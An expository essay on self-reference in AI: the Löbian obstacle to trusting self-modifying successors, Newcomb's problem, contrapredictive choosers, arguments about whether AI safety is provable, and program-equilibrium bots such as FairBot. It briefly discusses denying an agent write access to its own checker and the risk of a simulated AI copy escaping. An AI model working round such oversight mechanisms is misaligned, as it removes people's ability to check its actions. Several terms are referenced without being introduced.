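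To see why Löb's theorem holds, let S be any statement, and suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Using Gödel's method, we can write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". We reason within T. Suppose T proves L. That proof can be checked within T, so T also proves "T proves L". Together with L, this gives a proof of S in T, and S then follows by our assumption. We have now shown that if T proves L, then S. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. This proof can also be checked within T, so T proves "T proves L", and therefore proves S.

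Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is a false statement such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T is consistent", which T cannot prove unless T is inconsistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors similar to itself, much as a floor pattern repeats.

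One response is to give each agent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T10 can trust a successor that uses T9, which can trust one that uses T8. But after ten replacements, the agent uses T0 and cannot approve another successor of the same kind. If the designers know there will be at most a million replacements, they can start with T1,000,000, but the difficulty remains if there is no limit.

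An outsider who accepts that everything T proves is true can still certify A, B and all later versions that follow the same policy, so the obstacle does not make B unsafe or unpredictable. A can also make some comparisons without trusting T. For example, if B takes the same actions as A at the same times but uses less memory, A can prove that B is exactly as safe as A, without proving that either is safe.

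Limiting proof length does not by itself remove the obstacle. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

People often trust a system without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and had good reason to expect it to try to win. In their paper *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason as reliably about much more intelligent future versions of itself.

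Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that some attempts lead to a new problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point but has no deadline. It trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Other simple approaches avoid this problem but don't let the agent modify itself.

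There are also positive results. According to Soares's *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), his work with Fallenstein showed that some agents that act on proofs can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove certain basic facts. The report shows that causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with a specific structure are one such environment. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that results of this kind cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as choosing any option that is good enough.

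A simpler solution is to keep part of the system fixed. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean having a fixed component check a proof before each action, while the rest of the system rewrites itself to find proofs faster. The xv6 sandbox does something similar for simpler rules, since its limits hold however often a program inside it rewrites itself. The drawback is that the system can never improve the fixed component.

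Other researchers have dropped the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an informal follow-up that tries to weaken the paper's assumptions. According to the follow-up, the original theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, so it immediately knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No computer program can do this, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. The assumption also removes much of the original difficulty, which was to trust a successor that can work out things its predecessor can't.

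*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a hypothetical program that weighs informal mathematical arguments instead of requiring proofs. Such a program could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how it would work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the Löbian obstacle as a limit on self-improving systems, and accepts only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

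### Learning without rewriting code

Many AI systems change their behaviour without editing their own code. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections may accept an email on Monday and reject an identical one on Friday. Its program is the same on both days, but its stored data, such as the weights of a neural network, have changed.

If we treat all the corrections so far as part of the input, the filter always computes the same function. By Gumbau Mezquita's definition it has stopped changing, even though it may handle the same email differently every day. If we treat the weights as part of the program, every correction that changes them is a modification. Both descriptions are legitimate, so whether a system counts as self-modifying depends partly on where we draw the line between program and data.

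Fixed code can make a learning system easier to verify. Suppose the filter's ordinary code delivers every email from the user's contacts without running the neural network. We can then prove that training will never make the filter reject one of those emails. We can't predict how it will treat other emails next month unless we know which corrections it will receive, but those corrections are input, and unknown input makes ordinary programs hard to predict too.

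Schmidhuber contrasted his machine with traditional learning algorithms, which improve a system's behaviour but can't change their own method of learning. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, find that the improvement processes of current self-improving agents are also often rigid, and they argue that agents should learn to adapt these processes. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 post by Abram Demski about tiling research, was more enthusiastic about keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes very capable. This might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI will have the properties people want. If the agent can write software, developers would have to keep the algorithm fixed by denying the agent write access to its own training code and to the program that checks its actions.

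## Can a choice be predicted if the agent can respond to the prediction?

A person who learns of a prediction about their choice in time can choose differently, and so can an AI agent, even one whose code and training never change. This obstacle to prediction is much closer to the diagonal program in the proof of the halting theorem than to Rice's theorem, though people often confuse it with the latter. It is also easier to avoid.

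### Reading another agent's source code

*Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* was prompted by Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI. Arguments about such cases often assume that agent A can read agent B's source code and learn how B would respond to a threat. The paper suggests that Rice's theorem may rule this out. If A cannot determine B's decision theory (its rule for choosing between actions), then A cannot tell whether a threat would work, and blackmail seems to lose its point.

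The main reply was that a particular program such as B can still be predictable. A co-author of CSER's response to the containment argument also objected that, by the same reasoning, nobody could show anything about any program. Another reply rejected the halting theorem itself, claiming that Turing's proof restricts the solver so that it can never solve paradoxes. This is a mistake, because the proof places no restriction on the solver.

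Rice's theorem may not apply to the property in question, because it covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes rather than how. Suppose B calculates the expected value of each option before choosing, while another program looks up the same choices in a table. The two programs compute the same thing, so they have the same semantic properties, but only B calculates expected values.

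To blackmail B, A needs to know how B would respond to one particular threat, and has little need to know B's decision theory. If B is deterministic and always answers within a minute, A can find out by giving the threat to a copy of B.

### Newcomb's problem and a predictor that is right 51% of the time

Much of the literature on predicted choices concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

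Descriptions of the problem often make the predictor infallible, which may suggest that the halting theorem makes the whole situation impossible. But the problem does not need certainty. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. If we treat the agent's choice as evidence of what the predictor forecast, the expected winnings are:

- closed box only: p × $1,000,000
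- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher expected value when p is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 51%, for example, the expected value is $510,000 for taking one box and $491,000 for taking both. A predictor could be that accurate by knowing a little about the agent's past choices, without analysing its code.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains. They would take both boxes even if the predictor had never been wrong. Both sides can accept that the agent's choice is predictable, but they disagree about which choice is rational.

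### An agent that does the opposite

A real obstacle appears if the predictor has to announce its forecast and the agent is this program:

```
OPPOSE(forecast):
    if forecast = ONE BOX: return BOTH BOXES
    else:                  return ONE BOX
```

The agent takes both boxes if the predictor announces ONE BOX, and takes one if it announces BOTH BOXES. Any forecast the predictor announces will therefore be wrong, and a faster computer would not help.

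Yet OPPOSE is easy to understand. A predictor that plans to announce ONE BOX can privately write down BOTH BOXES and be right. The predictor can work out how OPPOSE will respond to each announcement, but neither announcement remains true once OPPOSE has received it. Other agents allow correct announcements. If an agent ignores the forecast and always takes one box, ONE BOX is correct, and if an agent does whatever the forecast says, either announcement is correct.

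An agent may also be able to work out the forecast for itself. Suppose it contains a copy of the predictor's program, PREDICT, and has 1,000 steps in which to choose:

```
CONTRARIAN():
    run PREDICT on the text of CONTRARIAN for up to 1,000 steps
    if PREDICT has returned ONE BOX:         return BOTH BOXES
    else if PREDICT has returned BOTH BOXES: return ONE BOX
    else:                                    return BOTH BOXES
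```

CONTRARIAN is a diagonal program with a time limit. If PREDICT finishes within 1,000 steps, its forecast is wrong. But suppose PREDICT simulates the agent until it chooses, and needs five steps to simulate each of the agent's steps. Simulating CONTRARIAN then takes about 5,000 steps. When CONTRARIAN's time runs out, only the first fifth of that calculation is done and there is no forecast yet, so CONTRARIAN takes both boxes. PREDICT eventually simulates this choice and returns BOTH BOXES, which is correct.

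The predictor can still finish its forecast on time despite the extra 4,000 steps by starting earlier or using a computer that is ten times as fast. But as the argument about CONTRARY_T showed, a predictor that is right about every agent with a deadline must sometimes do about as much computation as the agent.

Keeping the forecast secret can also avoid the obstacle, but only if the agent cannot reconstruct the forecast. Secrecy is enough against OPPOSE, which does nothing until somebody tells it the forecast, but not against a version of CONTRARIAN with plenty of time, which can compute the forecast itself. To prevent that, the predictor has to use a method or some data that the agent lacks.

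The obstacle also disappears if the agent does not contain the predictor. CONTRARIAN is built to defeat only PREDICT. A different program can simulate CONTRARIAN and report its choice correctly, even if CONTRARIAN has time to run PREDICT to the end. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheaper item contains no predictor, so it cannot compute a prediction and do the opposite.

### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

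Philosophers argued about agents that can respond to predictions long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used such an agent to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if the world is deterministic.

Scriven started with forecasts that fail because the person they concern learns of them. For example, an insurance company refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the company expects him to have an accident, so he takes more care and doesn't have one. Psychologists could avoid this problem by keeping their forecasts secret, but Scriven thought that a sufficiently well-informed chooser would defeat secret forecasts too.

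He called a person contrapredictive if proving the forecast wrong matters more to them than any difference between the options. Suppose such a person has all the predictor's information, and has the time and ability to work out everything that follows from it before choosing. If the information implied that they would choose option 3, they would work this out and choose something else. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast.

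The person could also choose at random among n options, which would leave the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. Duplicating the forecast works better because it always defeats the predictor. In Scriven's view, it also makes the prediction impossible even in secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Reversing its forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser duplicates the whole calculation, including the reversal, and acts against the final forecast.

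Scriven acknowledged that the chooser cannot falsify every possible prediction at once. If one predictor says ONE BOX and another says BOTH BOXES, and these are the only options, one of them must be right. In general, a person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. Scriven also claimed that the chooser could falsify forecasts about frequencies. If the predictor expects a certain kind of choice r% of the time, the chooser can make it (100 − r)% of the time. This method fails when r is 50, but the chooser could then pick another frequency.

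### The premise that Lewis and Richardson found

A year later, Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, identified a hidden assumption in the proof. Scriven needs a predictor with enough computing power to finish its forecast, because otherwise a failed prediction only shows that the predictor was too weak. He also needs a chooser with enough computing power to duplicate that forecast. But how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the assumption that both can finish their calculations when they face each other, which they call the Compatibility Premise.

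CONTRARIAN shows how the premise can fail. Let a be the number of steps the agent has and b the number the predictor has. The predictor finishes its simulation only if b is at least 5a, and the agent finishes duplicating it only if a is at least b. At least one of them must run out of time, because if both finished, a would be at least 5a, which is impossible for a positive number of steps. If the predictor runs out of time, it can only guess; otherwise, its forecast is right.

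According to Lewis and Richardson, ordinary language hides the assumption. For any given chooser, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some chooser could do enough. Summing this up as "both can do enough" makes it sound as if both could do so in the same contest. They accept that every predictor fails against some possible chooser, but Scriven wanted a single chooser who defeats every possible predictor, and his argument does not provide one. The order of "every" and "some" is easy to confuse in the halting theorem too.

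Lewis and Richardson also consider an unlimited chooser, who postpones the choice until the duplication is finished. No limited predictor could keep up with this person. But if choosers can be unlimited, so can predictors. If the Compatibility Premise is also false, the two would calculate forever and the choice would never happen. They deny that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

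Their objection does not help a predictor that has to announce its forecast, because OPPOSE needs almost no computing power. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a physical device that acts against any forecast revealed to it. She imagines connecting the device to the intelligence described by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe. If the intelligence were forced to reveal its forecast to the device, the forecast would be wrong, even given perfect knowledge of physics. This is compatible with determinism, because the revealed forecast is one of the causes of the device's action. An observer outside the universe who reveals nothing could still predict everything, including the false forecast.

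### Can an agent predict its own choice?

If an agent tries to forecast its own choice, the predictor and the agent have the same computing power and deadline. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that this explains why people feel free, whether or not the world is deterministic.

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, treats anything that makes decisions as a Turing machine, or "decider", that receives a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. By the halting theorem, no algorithm can predict every decider's response to every question. Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that are counted as answering no if they haven't answered within T steps. An algorithm can always predict what these deciders will do, but a diagonal argument shows that any general method must sometimes take more than T steps. He concludes that nobody, including the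 decider, can know a decision without going through a process at least as demanding as making it.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem, because a particular decision can still be easy to predict. Lloyd himself gives an example. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, presumably without simulating his brain.

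Lloyd allows that outsiders can predict a decision. He imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and reaches the decision first. He also writes that even if a neuroscientist had already predicted a person's decision from that person's brain signals, the decision would remain open from the person's point of view.

Lloyd ends with a test that people or machines can give themselves. It has four questions: do you make decisions, do you make them by reasoning that a computer could simulate, can you at least partly simulate yourself and other deciders, and can you predict your own decisions? Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that they have free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate anything, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass.

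He adds that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. This is right if the last question means predicting every decision by one general method, faster than making it, but it is wrong about many individual agents. Suppose a program can simulate any other program on weekdays but refuses every request on Sundays. On Saturday it can correctly report, in a fraction of a second, that it will refuse every request the next day.

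### The self-prediction argument against safe AI

In the essay *Pessimism about AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base an argument about AI on the difficulty of predicting oneself. They believe that making an AI safe requires predicting whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes, and they suspect that such a prediction is impossible when the AI is highly intelligent.

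They do not think the containment argument shows this, since the same reasoning would rule out reliable calculators. They want an argument about any particular intelligent system, and they base it on deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or belief:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If an algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent agent is safe, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of its deliberations about unsafe actions.
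3. So no such algorithm exists.

They support the second step with two further claims, that a safety algorithm must be simpler than the system it judges and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. They offer no proof of the first step, only the intuition that nobody can know where weighing reasons will lead without actually weighing them.

That intuition is plausible for the exact result of a hard decision, but a safety algorithm doesn't have to predict the exact result. For example, a chess program that searches for an hour before each move can't predict which move it will choose, but it can predict with certainty that the move will be legal, because its code plays only legal moves. Similarly, an agent might be unable to predict which of 10,000 permitted actions it will choose while being certain that it will choose one of them.

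Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a truly intelligent agent would also deliberate about whether to cause harm, and might decide either way. An agent that might decide to cause harm is not provably safe, so no correct algorithm would approve it. But to assume that every intelligent agent must be like this is to assume the conclusion. An agent could consider harmful actions at length and still be unable to carry them out, or it could follow a rule that always excludes them.

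A safe agent can also run the safety algorithm on itself without contradiction. It learns that it will not harm anyone, and then it doesn't. A contradiction arises only if the agent would respond to this verdict by causing harm, as a diagonal program would. The algorithm should refuse to approve such an agent, and a sound checker can do so because it doesn't have to approve every harmless agent.

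The claim that a safety algorithm must be simpler than the AI also fails to distinguish a program's length from its running time. A program that simulates other programs can be very short yet take longer to reach a result than the program it simulates. The agent may understand such a simulator perfectly and still not have time to run it before deciding.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an outside observer who knew someone's brain in enough detail could in principle predict whether they would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. People also predict their own choices with high confidence, for instance that they will not have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore accept that their argument does not apply to predictions that are only probable. They name two other ways to avoid its conclusion: building an AI that cannot run the safety algorithm on itself,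 and using a predictor that is more complex than the AI without being intelligent.

They find none of these options promising. When human survival is at stake, they want probabilities with provable margins of error, and nobody knows how to calculate those for a highly intelligent system. They also worry that a predictor complex enough to work might itself need checking. This is a fair concern if the predictor contains a running copy of the AI, since the copy could be as dangerous as the original if it escaped. The concern is weaker for a proof checker, which can be simple and never needs to run the AI.

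In a follow-up, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn says the self-prediction argument is based on intuition and is not essential to the essay's main point. He relies instead on computability, arguing that developers who want to guarantee safety must at least show that their system will not run arbitrary programs. SAFE_RUN, which runs any program but skips every harmful call, is a counterexample to that requirement. One commenter on the follow-up had long ago given up on guaranteeing safety and thought most people in the field had too. If most have, neither argument would change much.

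### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Researchers have designed programs that successfully predict each other, mostly for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

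*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which each player is a program that receives the other's source code before choosing. Its simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program devised by earlier researchers that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot therefore cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit CliqueBot.

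CliqueBot predicts its opponent's choice by comparing two pieces of text, which Rice's theorem does not prevent. But the method is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that two copies will both defect if one has a comment added to its code or is translated from Python into C++.

An obvious improvement is to simulate the opponent and do whatever it does. If both players do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever. Programmers can prevent this by having each program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate its opponent. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, and each level copies the cooperation from the one below. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers several designs that cooperate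 with themselves, including one of this kind.

Barasz and colleagues use proof in place of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch's version, from the paper on the bounded form of Löb's theorem, limits the length of the proof so that the program always halts:

```
FAIRBOT_k(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
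    if one proves that opponent cooperates with FAIRBOT_k:
        return COOPERATE
    else:
        return DEFECT
```

When FAIRBOT_k plays against itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. One would expect them to defect, because each copy seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

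Two copies of FAIRBOT_k cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust its own proofs. We can prove from FAIRBOT_k's code that if there is a short enough proof that it cooperates with itself, then it does. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a proof that it cooperates. Both copies find such a proof, so both cooperate.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with a program that is not identical to it. Critch proved that two different programs, even ones written in different programming languages, will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their limits on proof length are high enough.

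FairBot doesn't solve the halting problem, because it doesn't have to be right about every opponent. It works like a sound checker that may abstain, and it abstains by defecting when it finds no proof in time that its opponent will cooperate. If its axioms prove nothing false, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it may defect against one that would have cooperated.

This makes FairBot safe even against a diagonal program. Suppose the opponent runs FAIRBOT_k on the opponent's own text and then does the opposite. If FAIRBOT_k found a proof that this opponent cooperates, it would cooperate, so the opponent would defect and the proof would have proved something false. No such proof of up to k characters can therefore exist. FAIRBOT_k defects and the opponent cooperates, which gives FairBot 3 points and the opponent 0. A complete record of both programs running would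 prove that the opponent cooperates, but it is longer than k characters, so FairBot's search doesn't find it.

Barasz and colleagues see a weakness in FairBot: it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot could safely defect and get 3 points. Before it cooperates, their PrudentBot requires an additional proof, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

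These games also resemble Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on what kind of agent is choosing and is complete before the agent acts. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their choices at the same moment. Since neither printout can affect the other, a causal decision theorist might advise one of them to print DEFECT and collect 3 points. But a program that did this would have different code. Its opponent would have read that code, found no proof of cooperation and defected too.

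None of these programs is practical as written. If proofs use 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 possible texts of 1,000 characters, far too many to search. An opponent could supply the proof along with its code, as in proof-carrying code, so that FairBot would only have to check it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises proof-based programs of this kind in Lean, so a computer has checked every outcome it reports. Some of those outcomes depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

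Language models can also predict a program's behaviour from its code, without proofs and with some mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 88% of the strategies correctly when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that made random choices were harder to classify. Undecidability did not cause the errors, since each game lasted only ten rounds and the researchers obtained the correct answers by running the programs.
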